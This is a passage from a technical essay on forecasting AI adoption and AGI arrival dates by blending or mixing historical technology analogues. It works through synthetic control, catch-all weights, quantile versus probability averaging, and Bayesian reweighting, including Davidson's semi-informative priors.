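- The new case lies inside or close to the range of the comparison cases.
- The outcome doesn't swing widely for reasons peculiar to one case.
- The early record is long, the blend tracks it closely, and the underlying relationships stay stable.
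- Enough later data exist for the effect to show.

The conditions about the event and its effect matter less in a forecast. The others still apply, and several of them are hard to meet in the case of AI.

A blend always stays within the range of its analogues. In the adoption figures from the opening section, AI's 45% at age seven was above both the computer's 25% and the internet's 42%, so no blend of those two figures can equal it. (The internet figure is for about age six, and its level at exactly age seven may have been higher.) When AI is outside the range, the fitting procedure typically gives one analogue nearly all the weight and still misses in the same direction year after year. Small misses are normal, and *Synthetic Control* (2026) describes the case where no weighted average matches exactly as the main one of interest in practice. Abadie advises against using the method when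 the misses are large.

Averaging growth rates instead of levels sometimes helps, since a technology can be ahead of its analogues in level and still grow at a rate within their range. However, growth rates are noisier. Dropping the rule that shares must be non-negative and sum to one risks overfitting. In a simulation in *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022), an unrestricted regression cut the error on the early record from 0.23 to zero but raised the error in later periods from 0.33 to 0.54.

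A perfect early fit can be a warning sign if the record is short. In another of their simulations, only one of 19 comparison cases shared the new case's underlying trend, so the ideal blend would have given that case all the weight. With 20 early periods, that case got nearly all the weight. With four, the blend fitted the early periods perfectly, but the right case's weight fell to 0.79 and the later errors were large. With four periods and 199 comparison cases, the fit was again perfect, but the right case got no weight. Annual surveys of AI use provide about four data points.

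Kellogg and colleagues found the same weak link between fit and accuracy in real data. For each of 13 Spanish regions, they fitted a blend of other regions to data from the 1960s and used it to predict income per person from 1970 to 1997. Nothing unusual had happened to these regions, so a good blend should have kept tracking them. Andalusia had the best early fit, with a typical error of $3 per person, but its later error was $501. Cantabria's early fit was almost as close, and its later error was $116.

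Kellogg and colleagues suspect interpolation bias in cases like Andalusia's. A forecaster can check for it by comparing AI with each contributing analogue separately. If the analogues differ greatly from AI and from one another, and only their average matches, the forecast depends on the outcome being linear in the traits. To reduce this bias, Kellogg and colleagues average the synthetic control with the closest individual matches, using the early record to set the weight on each. In data from one country, the combined method had an average error of $261, a modest improvement on $289 for synthetic control alone. Matching alone had an average error of $496.

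Averaging can also hide abrupt change. Suppose three analogues each jumped from 5% to 50% adoption within a year, in years 5, 10 and 15. An equal blend rises in three steps of 15 points, so it never shows the 45-point jump seen in all three. The forecaster can catch this by comparing the blend's largest one-year rise with each analogue's. Aligning the analogues at take-off restores the jump, but the forecaster must then separately forecast when AI will take off. Blending will also smooth out most declines if they came at different ages. The review by Goodwin and colleagues cites evidence that many products' adoption fell sharply after rapid growth and took several years to recover.

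The most useful general check is to hold back the latest data. Abadie refitted the German blend as if reunification had come in 1980, and it still tracked West Germany through the following decade. In the survey example, the blend fitted to years 6 and 8 alone predicts 20.7% for year 10, and the single S-curve predicts 22.9%. The survey figure was 21%, which favours the blend, but a sampling error of two points would be enough to explain the difference.

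### Projecting the blend forward

To project forward, the forecaster multiplies each analogue's later values by its share and adds the results. If one analogue has only 30 years of data and the others have more, the forecaster must extend its curve or drop it after year 30. Dropping it and rescaling the other shares would put a jump in the forecast that has nothing to do with AI.

The final level of adoption needs to be estimated separately. In their review, Goodwin and colleagues say that analogues are unlikely to estimate it reliably, because market sizes change over time. A forecaster can express each analogue's adoption as a percentage of its own final level, blend those percentages, and multiply the result by an estimate of how many workers could ever use AI.

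A single forecast line doesn't show the uncertainty. Abadie suggests recalculating the blend with each contributing case left out in turn. For West Germany, every version still showed that reunification had lowered income per person. In the two-curve example, leaving out one analogue changes the forecast for year 25 to either 9.5% or 99.8%. The forecaster can also vary the starting date and the scale and publish the range of results. If each analogue comes with a full probability distribution, quantile averaging gives the blend a spread. These methods don't cover the possibility that every analogue is a bad guide, but a mixture can include a catch-all for that case.

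Abadie also recommends publishing the weights before the outcomes are known, so that researchers can't adjust them to get a result they like. The same precaution suits AI forecasts, and it gives the forecaster a fixed starting point for refitting the shares later.

### How well averaged analogies have forecast

The closest test comes from consumer electronics. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, used 23 products launched in the United States before 1995, such as video recorders and fax machines, to forecast annual sales of 21 later ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They fitted each older product with the Bass model, in which the rate of new adoption is

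(p + qY/m)(m − Y)

Y is the number of adopters so far and m is the eventual total. The coefficient p measures how readily people adopt without being influenced by earlier adopters, and q measures how strongly they imitate them. The researchers averaged p and q across analogies and ran the model forward for each new product. They measured error as a percentage of the product's average annual sales:

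| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| One analogy picked at random | 69% |
| The most similar analogy | 65% |
| The three most similar | 59% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 analogies | 53% |
| The best single analogy, chosen with hindsight | 30% |

Averaging several analogies improved the forecasts, with most of the gain coming from the first five or six. Surprisingly, when the researchers scored products for similarity on 13 attributes, including portability, price and launch date, the most similar analogy was not significantly better than a random one. Averages taken from published studies did no better than a random analogy, with errors of 69% and 103%.

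This result is partly arithmetic. When a forecaster averages several forecasts of the same number, the error of the result can't exceed their average error, because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Averaging p and q doesn't guarantee this, but the same offsetting probably helps. Beating a random analogy is therefore a weak test. The hindsight figure of 30% shows that the list often contained a single analogy that was much better, but the forecasters had no reliable way to identify it in advance.

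The study averaged coefficients, so each forecast was a single Bass curve without the plateau that averaging adoption levels can produce. It doesn't show how well a point-by-point blend would have performed. A real forecast would probably have larger errors, because the researchers estimated each new product's eventual total from its actual sales.

The later products also had higher values of q than the earlier ones, even after the researchers allowed for their shorter records. A regression that predicted q from each product's traits underestimated it by 0.26 on average, when the typical q for the older products was below 0.5. If adoption keeps getting faster with each generation of technology, a blend of past technologies will underestimate how fast AI spreads, however carefully the forecaster sets the shares.

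Averaging did less well in Green and Armstrong's study of conflicts. When they pooled all 210 analogies in four different ways, accuracy was only 39% or 40%, compared with 46% for the top-rated analogies. Experts who supplied two or more analogies did produce accurate forecasts more often than those who supplied one (56% of the time against 38%), but each forecast used only the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar. The benefit of a second analogy therefore seems to have come from having a choice, or from the knowledge of experts who could think of more than one.

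The two studies probably disagree in large part because they forecast different kinds of outcome. Sales are quantities, so an estimate that is too high can offset one that is too low. The conflicts ended in decisions, such as whether nurses would strike or a takeover would succeed, so pooling could only count votes for each option. The studies therefore give some support for blending when forecasting how many people will use AI, but little when forecasting whether a particular event will happen.

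## Building a mixture forecast

To build a mixture, the forecaster writes a full probability distribution for each analogue, gives each analogue a probability, reserves some probability in case none is a good guide, and averages the distributions, weighted by these probabilities. The example here uses the fast and slow analogues again to forecast the year in which half of all workers use AI. Its numbers are illustrative.

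### Distributions and weights

The forecaster writes a distribution for each analogue, assuming that analogue is the right guide. A single date would be too precise because AI could resemble the internet and still spread somewhat faster or slower than the internet did. For example, the half-adoption date might be normally distributed with a mean of year 10 and a standard deviation of 3 years under the fast analogue, and a mean of year 40 and a standard deviation of 12 years under the slow one.

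Doubts about whether an analogue is the right guide should lower its weight in the mixture. A forecaster who also widens that analogue's distribution because of those doubts counts them twice.

If the forecaster has no reason to think that AI shares one analogue's causes more than another's, equal weights are a sensible start. Wang and colleagues report that equal weights are often hard to beat, in part because weights estimated from little data are unreliable. But each analogue's weight then depends on what else is on the list. Electricity gets half the weight if the only other analogue is the internet, but a quarter if radio and television are added, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. The forecaster can avoid this by grouping similar analogues, giving each group a weight, and dividing that weight among its members.

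In the example, the fast analogue gets 50% of the weight and the slow one 40%. The remaining 10% goes to a catch-all, in case neither analogue is a good guide, and is spread evenly over years 0 to 100.

### Averaging the probabilities

For any given year, the forecaster takes the chance that half adoption has happened by then under each part of the mixture, multiplies it by that part's weight, and adds the results. For year 40 the sum is

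0.5 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.1 × 40% = 74%

| Half adoption by year | Fast analogue | Slow analogue | Catch-all | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.0% | 0.6% | 10% | 26.2% |
| 20 | 100.0% | 4.8% | 20% | 53.9% |
| 40 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 40% | 74.0% |
| 60 | 100.0% | 95.2% | 60% | 94.1% |
| 80 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 80% | 98.0% |

The most likely date for half adoption is about year 10, the median is year 15 and the mean is year 26. A forecaster could defend any of these as the central forecast, but each would give readers a different impression. There is only a 5% chance that half adoption will fall between years 16 and 24, which lie between the median and the mean. It is safer to publish the range as well, with a 10% chance of half adoption by about year 7 and a 10% chance that it comes after year 53.

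Simulation is easier when the forecast is a whole adoption curve. The forecaster draws an analogue according to the weights, draws a complete curve from that analogue's distribution, and repeats this thousands of times. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, point out that pooling sampled trajectories from all the models amounts to averaging their probabilities. Each curve has to come from a single analogue, because drawing a new one every year would make adoption jump between the fast path and the slow one.

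### The catch-all

If the weights on the listed analogues add up to 100%, the forecaster assumes that one of them must be the right guide. Wang and colleagues criticise Bayesian model averaging for the same assumption. It is hard to defend for AI, which may be unlike every technology on the list.

The catch-all has little effect on the middle of the forecast but a very large effect on the tails. In the example, it has a tenth of the weight, and the chance that half adoption takes more than 80 years is 2.0%. Without it, and with the other two weights scaled up to fill the gap, that chance would be 0.02%.

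If c is the catch-all's weight, q is the chance of the extreme outcome under the catch-all, and a is the chance of it under the listed analogues combined, the tail risk is

c × q + (1 − c) × a

When a is close to zero, the answer is roughly c times q, so it depends almost entirely on how much weight the catch-all has and how widely it spreads that weight. The next table gives the chance that half adoption takes more than 80 years:

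| Weight of the catch-all | Spread over years 0–80 | Spread over years 0–100 | Spread over years 0–160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 0.02% | 4.0% | 10.0% |

A catch-all that stops at year 80 adds nothing to this tail, whatever its weight. If the catch-all runs from year 0 to year 100, raising its weight from zero to 20% moves the median only from about year 14 to about year 20 but increases the tail risk about two-hundredfold. A tail risk taken from a mixture of historical analogues can therefore reflect little more than the forecaster's opinion about the catch-all. Readers can judge that opinion only if the forecaster publishes the catch-all's weight and range separately.

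To choose the range, the forecaster can imagine learning that every analogue on the list was a poor guide, and write down what they would then believe. That distribution should usually be wider than any of the others. It may include some chance that half adoption never happens. The mixture then has no mean date, but it has a median as long as its chance of "never" is below 50%.

Choosing the weight is harder, but a simple calculation gives a benchmark. Suppose the forecaster has n past technologies and no reason to expect AI to rank anywhere in particular among them in speed. AI is then equally likely to take any of n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is either faster or slower than all of them is 2 / (n + 1). That is 33% with five analogues and 67% with the two in the example. The mixture gives only 52% to dates before year 10 or after year 40, so by this standard it is somewhat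 too narrow, even with its catch-all. The benchmark assumes that AI belongs to the same pool as the past technologies, which Yudkowsky and others dispute, but someone who thinks AI is unlike them has even more reason to put probability outside the range of the analogues.

### Where the spread comes from

For the half-adoption date, with the catch-all counted as a third analogue, the earlier formula for a mixture's variance (within the analogues plus between them) comes to

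Σ wᵢ σᵢ² + Σ wᵢ (μᵢ − μ)² = 145 + 264 = 409

which gives a standard deviation of about 20 years. If the forecaster found out which part of the mixture was right, the variance would fall on average to 145, so almost two-thirds of the uncertainty is about the choice of guide. The catch-all has a tenth of the weight but contributes a third of the variance.

Howerton and colleagues compare this kind of averaging with quantile averaging using two equally weighted forecasts of new infections, both normal curves. One has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5.

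For normal curves, quantile averaging is the same as averaging the means and the standard deviations, so the result is another normal curve, with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. Its single peak is at a value that was not especially likely under either forecast.

Probability averaging gives peaks close to 100 and 120, with a shallow dip between them. The average variance within the forecasts is (10² + 5²) / 2, or 62.5. Both means are 10 away from the overall mean of 110, so the variance between them is 100. The total variance is 162.5, so the standard deviation is 12.7.

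| | Quantile averaging | Probability averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 110 | 110 |
| Median | 110 | 113 |
| Standard deviation | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| Chance of fewer than 90 infections | 0.4% | 7.9% |
| Chance of more than 130 infections | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The standard deviations differ by a factor of less than two, but the chance of fewer than 90 infections differs by a factor of about 20. The forecast centred on 100 gives that outcome a 16% chance, but quantile averaging reduces that chance to almost zero.

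### A mixture in name only

Writers on AI sometimes recommend a mixture and then describe a blend. *Forecasting*, an online textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, suggests turning each forecast into a probability distribution and combining them "using mixture models". In its example, past cases suggest 3 to 4 years between major breakthroughs, while extrapolating the growth of computing power suggests 1.5 to 2 years. The chapter says a combined model might predict 2 to 3 years, with wider confidence intervals.

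A mixture would put most of its probability outside the chapter's predicted range of 2 to 3 years. The chapter doesn't give weights or explain how much probability each method's range holds, so this example assumes that the methods count equally and that each range holds 80% of its method's probability, with 10% on either side. The mixture then gives a 40% chance each to 1.5 to 2 years and 3 to 4 years, and only about 10% to the years between them.

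Quantile averaging comes much closer to the chapter's figure. Averaging the lower ends of the two ranges gives 2.25 years, and averaging the upper ends gives 3. But that range is only nine months wide, narrower than the input range of 3 to 4 years. The wider intervals in the chapter's conclusion would come from a mixture, whose central 80% runs from about 1.6 to 3.8 years if the two distributions are normal. So the chapter's middle value comes from quantile averaging and its uncertainty from a mixture.

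Blending may well be better here. If past cases and computing trends are two rough measurements of the same interval, their errors could partly cancel, and the true value could easily lie between them. CeSIA would then need to replace "mixture models" with "averaging" and drop the claim about wider intervals. If the methods are rival accounts of how progress works, the conclusion should instead give roughly even odds of a short interval and a long one.

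### Tests of the two kinds of averaging

Howerton and colleagues tested both methods on simulated epidemics. They built four versions of a simple model in which an infection spreads through 1,000 people over 52 weeks. Each version had a different average transmission rate. In one set of runs, people lost their immunity after about half a year in two of the versions and kept it in the other two.

There are 500 to 1,000 infections in the year if immunity lasts or the disease dies out after one wave, and 1,500 to 2,000 if immunity fades and the disease persists. Averaging the models' probabilities kept both possibilities, but averaging their quantiles moved the higher peak down to between 1,000 and 1,500 infections, where few of the simulated epidemics ended up.

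The researchers then generated 1,000 outcomes for each of ten possible futures and scored the forecasts by how near the outcome they had placed their probability. Probability averaging scored better for 84% of the outcomes. When the researchers instead gave every model an even chance of fading immunity, the two methods produced similar distributions. The choice of method therefore mattered much more when the models disagreed about how the disease worked than when each model allowed for both possibilities.

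The results were different for the number of infections in the worst week. That week usually comes in the first wave, before immunity fades, so the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. Quantile averaging scored better for 54% of outcomes overall, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates, which made the models' differences resemble random errors around the truth.

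These results support using a mixture for analogues that describe different mechanisms, and a blend for estimates that scatter around one answer. However, the true transmission rate in the simulations was always either one model's rate or the average of all four, and immunity always behaved as some of the models assumed. The simulations therefore didn't test the case the catch-all is meant to cover, where every model is wrong.

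Evidence from economic forecasting favours quantile averaging. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) compared the two methods using forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the long-running US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles did better both when the average probability forecast was too narrow and when it was too wide. Professional forecasters of next year's inflation probably use much the same data and similar methods, so much of their disagreement is likely to be noise. Historical analogues for AI, such as electricity and nuclear weapons, differ from each other far more than these forecasters do.

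Quantile averaging also did badly in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, which examines 49 studies in which experts gave probability distributions for uncertain quantities. In 28 of them, the quantile average failed a standard test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level, meaning that an accurate forecaster would do that badly less than 5% of the time. Combinations that weighted the experts by their performance failed in only three studies, about as many as chance alone would produce. Historical analogues can't be weighted this way because they have no track record in forecasting AI.

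A forecaster can also use both methods in the same forecast. Howerton and colleagues note that predictions may fall into groups with similar assumptions, and that one method may suit combining predictions within a group while another suits combining the groups. Suppose three analysts study the slow analogue and put AI's half-adoption date at year 35, 40 and 45, each with a standard deviation of 12 years. They are estimating the same thing, so quantile averaging is reasonable and gives a distribution centered on year 40 with a standard deviation of 12 years. The forecaster can then mix that distribution with the one for the fast analogue.

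### When the average is too wide

A forecaster is well calibrated if outcomes occur as often as the forecasts imply. For example, a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile. Theorists have proved that averaging the probabilities from several well-calibrated forecasts gives a forecast that is too wide to be well calibrated, unless the forecasts are identical.

Suppose AI adoption in some future year depends on two independent influences, prices and regulation, and each can move it up or down with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. One forecaster knows what will happen to prices, and another knows what will happen to regulation. Both are well calibrated, so each gives a forecast with a standard deviation of 10 points to account for the influence they can't foresee.

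If we average the two people's probabilities, the variance within the forecasts is 100 and the variance between them averages 50, for a total of 150 and a standard deviation of about 12 points. But the mean of the two forecasts is more accurate than either one, because it uses both people's knowledge. Its squared error averages 50, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 7 points. The combined distribution should therefore be narrower than either forecast, but averaging the probabilities makes it wider because the forecasts disagree. Quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of 10 points, which is closer but still too wide.

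Both forecasters in this example are right, but each has only part of the information. In a mixture of exclusive analogues, only one analogue is the right guide. If the fast analogue really has a 50% chance of being that guide, the slow one 40% and the catch-all 10%, and their distributions are accurate, the mixture is perfectly calibrated. The theorem therefore gives no reason to avoid such a mixture, but it is a reason to be careful when pooling several people's forecasts, since they usually have different information about the same question.

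Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) pool forecasts in this way in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They asked each expert for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, fitted a curve to each set of answers, and averaged the curves' probabilities. Experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 49% of the total variance across questions, and disagreement between experts for the other 51%. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median of the experts' own 25th-to-75th percentile ranges was 9% to 28%, while the same range in the pooled distribution was 7.3% to 34.6%. Murphy and colleagues caution that this pooling method is not necessarily the most accurate, and that the tails may be less reliable because the fitted curves extend well beyond the percentiles the experts gave.

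Statisticians have proposed several corrections for excess width. One is to trim the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. Another is to take the median of the forecasts' probabilities at each value, which amounts to trimming all but the middle one or two. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

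Trimming is risky with historical analogues because it can remove the one that represents an extreme but real possibility. In their epidemic simulations, Howerton and colleagues added a model with a much higher transmission rate than the others and found that trimming improved the probability average for 69% of outcomes in the worst week. But they never set the true rate that high, so the extra model was always wrong. Nobody forecasting AI can be that sure that an extreme analogue is wrong.

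Wang and colleagues review two other corrections that change the shape of the result. The spread-adjusted pool narrows each forecast around its own median before averaging. The beta-transformed pool averages first and then passes the cumulative probability F through an adjustable S-shaped curve. If both of the curve's settings are 2, the new probability is 3F² − 2F³, so a 5% chance of a very low outcome becomes 0.7%. Forecasters normally choose the settings by checking many old forecasts against what happened, which isn't possible for the long-run effects of AI. The review cites case studies in which these more elaborate methods did about as well as a plain average of probabilities.

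Whether a correction helps depends partly on how far ahead the forecasts extend. In a review of infectious disease forecasting, Shandross and colleagues report that a plain probability average tends to be too wide at short range. For longer-range projections of COVID-19, a trimmed probability average did best because the individual models were more overconfident and the extra width partly offset this, though no method did best everywhere. Long-range AI forecasts may be overconfident for similar reasons, so a forecaster should have a specific reason to think a mixture is too wide before narrowing it.

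### An expert panel's probabilities

The panel's 2026 answers on the Technological Richter Scale, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, are a real example of probability weights. For AI's impact by 2040, the panel put 35% on Level 8 (electricity), 24% on Level 9 (agriculture), 11% on Level 10 (the rise of humans) and 30% on lower levels. The percentages are probabilities rather than shares because AI's total impact can reach only one level. The levels range from a leading brand of windscreen wiper to an event that changes the fate of the planet, so the list hardly needs a catch-all category.

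The experts gave a 65% chance that AI's impact would not be at Level 8, electricity's level, and they considered a larger impact exactly as likely as one at Level 8. News reports could still shorten this to "experts expect AI to be like electricity", because Level 8 is both the most likely level and the median, and the mean is close to 8.

Very different beliefs can also produce a mean of 8. Someone certain of Level 8 has that mean, and so does someone who gives even chances to Level 6 (the video recorder) and Level 10. The panel's distribution has a standard deviation of about one level, or roughly a tenfold difference in impact, if the remaining 30% is all at Level 7, and a larger one if some of it is lower. A government that planned only for a technology with the impact of electricity would be ignoring a 35% chance of something much bigger.

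Averaging across experts hides information too. The 11% for Level 10 could mean that every expert gave it about 11%, or that one in nine was certain and the rest ruled it out. Those two panels would react very differently to new evidence.

The levels only roughly represent analogues because they measure the size of an impact, not how it comes about. In the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Silver puts electricity and the internet together at Level 8, although they spread at different speeds. He puts agriculture and nuclear weapons together at Level 9, although agriculture fed the world's population and nuclear weapons could destroy it. To get weights for a mixture of analogues, a forecaster would have to divide each level's probability among the technologies in it, and the survey includes no guidance on how to do that. The weights will also never be tested directly, because Murphy and colleagues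 decided not to resolve the question, which they called "inherently subjective".

When the panel first faced the question in the summer of 2025, the experts put the chance of Level 9 or above at 32%. In 2026 they put it at 35%, although not all the same people answered both times. Among experts who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share who considered Level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Some individual forecasts moved further than the mean. Among participants who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

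## Changing the weights as evidence arrives

A mixture's weights are probabilities, so a forecaster can revise them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing probabilities in the light of evidence. Each analogue's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the observation:

new wᵢ = wᵢLᵢ / Σ wⱼLⱼ

The likelihood, Lᵢ, is the probability of the observation if analogue i is the right guide. Only the ratio between likelihoods affects how the weights change. If two analogues start with equal weights and the observation was three times as probable under one as under the other, their weights become 75% and 25%, whether the likelihoods were 60% and 20% or 0.6% and 0.2%. The expert panel's probability of an impact at Level 9 or above rose from 32% to 35% in a year. A likelihood ratio of about 1.14 would produce that change.

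To update a blend, the forecaster refits its shares to the data without using the old shares. An observation halfway between two analogues therefore resets the shares to 50% each. The same observation leaves a mixture's weights unchanged if the margin of error is the same around each analogue.

### A survey in year 5

The fast and slow curves show how much the two methods' results can differ (all numbers are illustrative). In year 5, the fast curve predicts 11.9% adoption and the slow one 0.5%. Suppose each has a weight of one half and a survey finds 4%.

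The forecaster needs a margin of error, because neither curve predicted exactly 4%. Suppose the error is normally distributed in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 1.5. One standard deviation either side of the prediction is then 2.9% to 38% for the fast curve and 0.1% to 2.3% for the slow one.

| | Adoption | Log-odds | Gap from survey in log-odds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
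| Fast analogue | 11.9% | −2.00 | 1.18 | 7.9 |
| Survey | 4.0% | −3.18 | | |
| Slow analogue | 0.5% | −5.25 | 2.07 | 3.5 |

For a normal error with standard deviation σ, the likelihood of a gap d is proportional to e^(−d²/2σ²). The exponential is 0.735 for the fast analogue and 0.385 for the slow one, a ratio of 1.91. The fast analogue's weight rises from 50% to 1.91 / 2.91, or about 66%.

To refit the blend, the forecaster finds the share s that gives 4% adoption:

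s = (4 − 0.52) / (11.92 − 0.52) = 0.305

The fast analogue's share therefore falls from 50% to about 31%. For year 25, both methods began with a mean forecast of 54.6%. The new means are

- mixture: 0.656 × 99.8% + 0.344 × 9.5% = 69%
- blend: 0.305 × 99.8% + 0.695 × 9.5% = 37%

The same survey has raised one forecast by 14 percentage points and lowered the other by more than 17.

A forecaster who thinks the weights are shares might still hesitate to discard the old ones because of a single survey. They can instead put a probability distribution on the shares and update it. If every share was equally likely beforehand and the survey's error has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the fast analogue's average share falls to 40% instead of 31%, and the mean forecast for year 25 is 46%.

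### How the error is measured

The two methods moved in opposite directions because they measured distance differently. The survey result is closer to the slow curve in percentage points and closer to the fast one in log-odds. Any result between 2.6% and 6.2% would also have moved them in opposite directions.

The mixture itself can go either way, depending on the error that the forecaster assumes:

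| Assumed error (standard deviation) | New weight of fast analogue | Mean forecast for year 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in log-odds | 99.7% | 99% |
| 1 in log-odds | 81% | 83% |
| 1.5 in log-odds | 66% | 69% |
| 3 in log-odds | 54% | 58% |
| 8 percentage points | 40% | 46% |
| 4 percentage points | 17% | 25% |
| 2 percentage points | 0.2% | 10% |

This is consistent with the earlier point that a mixture stays the same on any scale. Converting a given distribution from percentages to log-odds multiplies every analogue's likelihood by the same factor, so the weights don't change. But a normal error in log-odds and a normal error in percentage points are different assumptions about how technologies deviate from their analogues.

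The blend is just as sensitive. Averaging log-odds instead of adoption levels gives the fast analogue a refitted share of 64% and raises the forecast for year 25 from 37% to 95%.

Log-odds are the better choice for a mixture at this stage of adoption, because a normal error of 4 percentage points around the slow curve's 0.5% would mean a 45% chance of negative adoption. The size of the error is harder to choose. Sampling error in a survey of 1,000 people would be only about 0.16 in log-odds, so nearly all of the assumed 1.5 has to come from the possibility that AI departs from an analogue even when that analogue is the right guide. Forecasters could estimate the size of such departures by measuring how far past technologies were from their own closest analogues at the same age. If that isn't possible, they should publish the new weights for several sizes of error, as in the table above, rather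 than for only one.

### Davidson's rules for the arrival of AGI

The clearest example of this kind of updating in AI forecasting is Davidson's 2021 report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. It put weights on several rules for the yearly chance of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), then revised the weights because nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The numbers are now out of date, but the method is still useful and the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

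Davidson asked what a person could reasonably believe about AGI's arrival after going into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and hearing only how many researchers and how much computing power the field had, and that AGI did not yet exist. Laplace's rule of succession is a natural starting point. If an event has not happened in n trials, the rule gives it a 1 / (n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Counting each year of research as a trial, the 64 failures by the end of 2020 give a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which is far too high for such an ambitious project.

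Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a number m that the forecaster chooses, so that the yearly chance is 1 / (m + n). This chance, given that the event has not happened yet, is called the hazard. It starts at 1/m and falls with each failure, because failure is evidence that the task is hard. With a first-year chance of 1/100, for example, the hazard after 64 failures is 1/164. The full model also has a setting for how strongly failures count. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, shows that 100 failures reduce a first-year chance of 1/100 to 1/200 at Davidson's usual setting, but only to 1/110 at a setting ten times as high.

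The first-year chance is where historical analogues come in. Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, describes four reference classes:

- Ambitious goals that a serious scientific field is trying to reach got the most weight. Such fields have often succeeded within decades, so Davidson wanted at least a 5% chance of AGI in the first 50 years, which requires a first-year chance of about 1/1000 or more.
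- Technologies that transformed work and society got some weight. Davidson counted only two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and inferred a first-year chance of at most 1/100.
- Other exciting technologies now in development got little weight. They also suggested an upper limit, because similar reasoning about all of them shouldn't predict far more breakthroughs than actually occur.
- Famous mathematical conjectures got the least weight. The time mathematicians took to resolve them suggested a 6% chance of AGI by 2036.

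Davidson used judgement to combine these classes into a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. The classes have no distributions of their own, so this step is neither a blend nor a mixture. The mixture is at the level above, where each complete rule for the hazard is assigned a probability.

### Deriving the 2020 weights

Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weights to first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. To update the weights, the forecaster needs the probability of 64 years without AGI under each rule. Let

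b = 1 / (first-year chance) − 1

After k failures the hazard is 1 / (b + 1 + k), so the chance of another failure is (b + k) / (b + k + 1). Multiplying these chances for n years gives

b/(b + 1) × (b + 1)/(b + 2) × … × (b + n − 1)/(b + n) = b / (b + n)

because every term except the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. With n = 64:

| First-year chance | b | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 1956 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036 |
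|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 9/73 = 12.3% | 33.3% | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 99/163 = 60.7% | 33.3% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 999/1063 = 94.0% | 33.3% | 56.3% | 1.5% |

The chances of no AGI by 2020 add up to 167.0%, and dividing each by that total gives the new weights. The last column applies the same formula to the next 16 years, giving 16 / (b + 80).

The chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% with the old weights (the plain average of the last column) and 5.4% with the new ones. The 64 failures lower the hazard under each rule and also shift weight toward the more pessimistic rules. Bayes' rule requires both steps when a forecaster is unsure of both the rule and the hazard under it, so this isn't double counting.

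The revision is large here mainly because the list includes a very optimistic rule. It is much smaller within Davidson's preferred range. With equal initial weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, the forecast falls from 5.2% to 4.4%.

The starting date matters more. If serious work on AGI began in 2000, a date Davidson also considered, there had been only 20 failures by 2020. The weights on the three rules become 15%, 39% and 46%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is almost 11%, about twice the figure for a 1956 start.

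Davidson's final mixture had three kinds of rule. One counted calendar years as trials, and the other two counted percentage increases in research effort and in computing power, which were both growing quickly. With central assumptions, these gave chances of AGI by 2036 of 4%, 8% and 15% respectively. The central forecast started with a 30% weight on each kind and 10% on AGI being impossible. After updating, it gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson considered defensible gave chances from 1% to 18% by 2036.

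The possibility that AGI can never be built works like a catch-all that covers only one end of the range. It makes every year of failure certain, so its weight can only rise until AGI arrives. Davidson tested an initial weight of 20% on it, with the other 80% on a single calendar-year rule:

| First-year chance in the other rule | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2036 without "impossible" |
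|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

The most optimistic rule ends up with a lower forecast than the one that starts at 1/100, because 64 years of failure is so improbable under it that most of the weight moves to "impossible". Davidson considered such a large shift implausible and took it as a reason to avoid high first-year chances. The same problem can arise with any short list of rules, since when one fails badly, its weight moves to whatever else the forecaster happened to include.

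### Why fixed weights give inconsistent predictions

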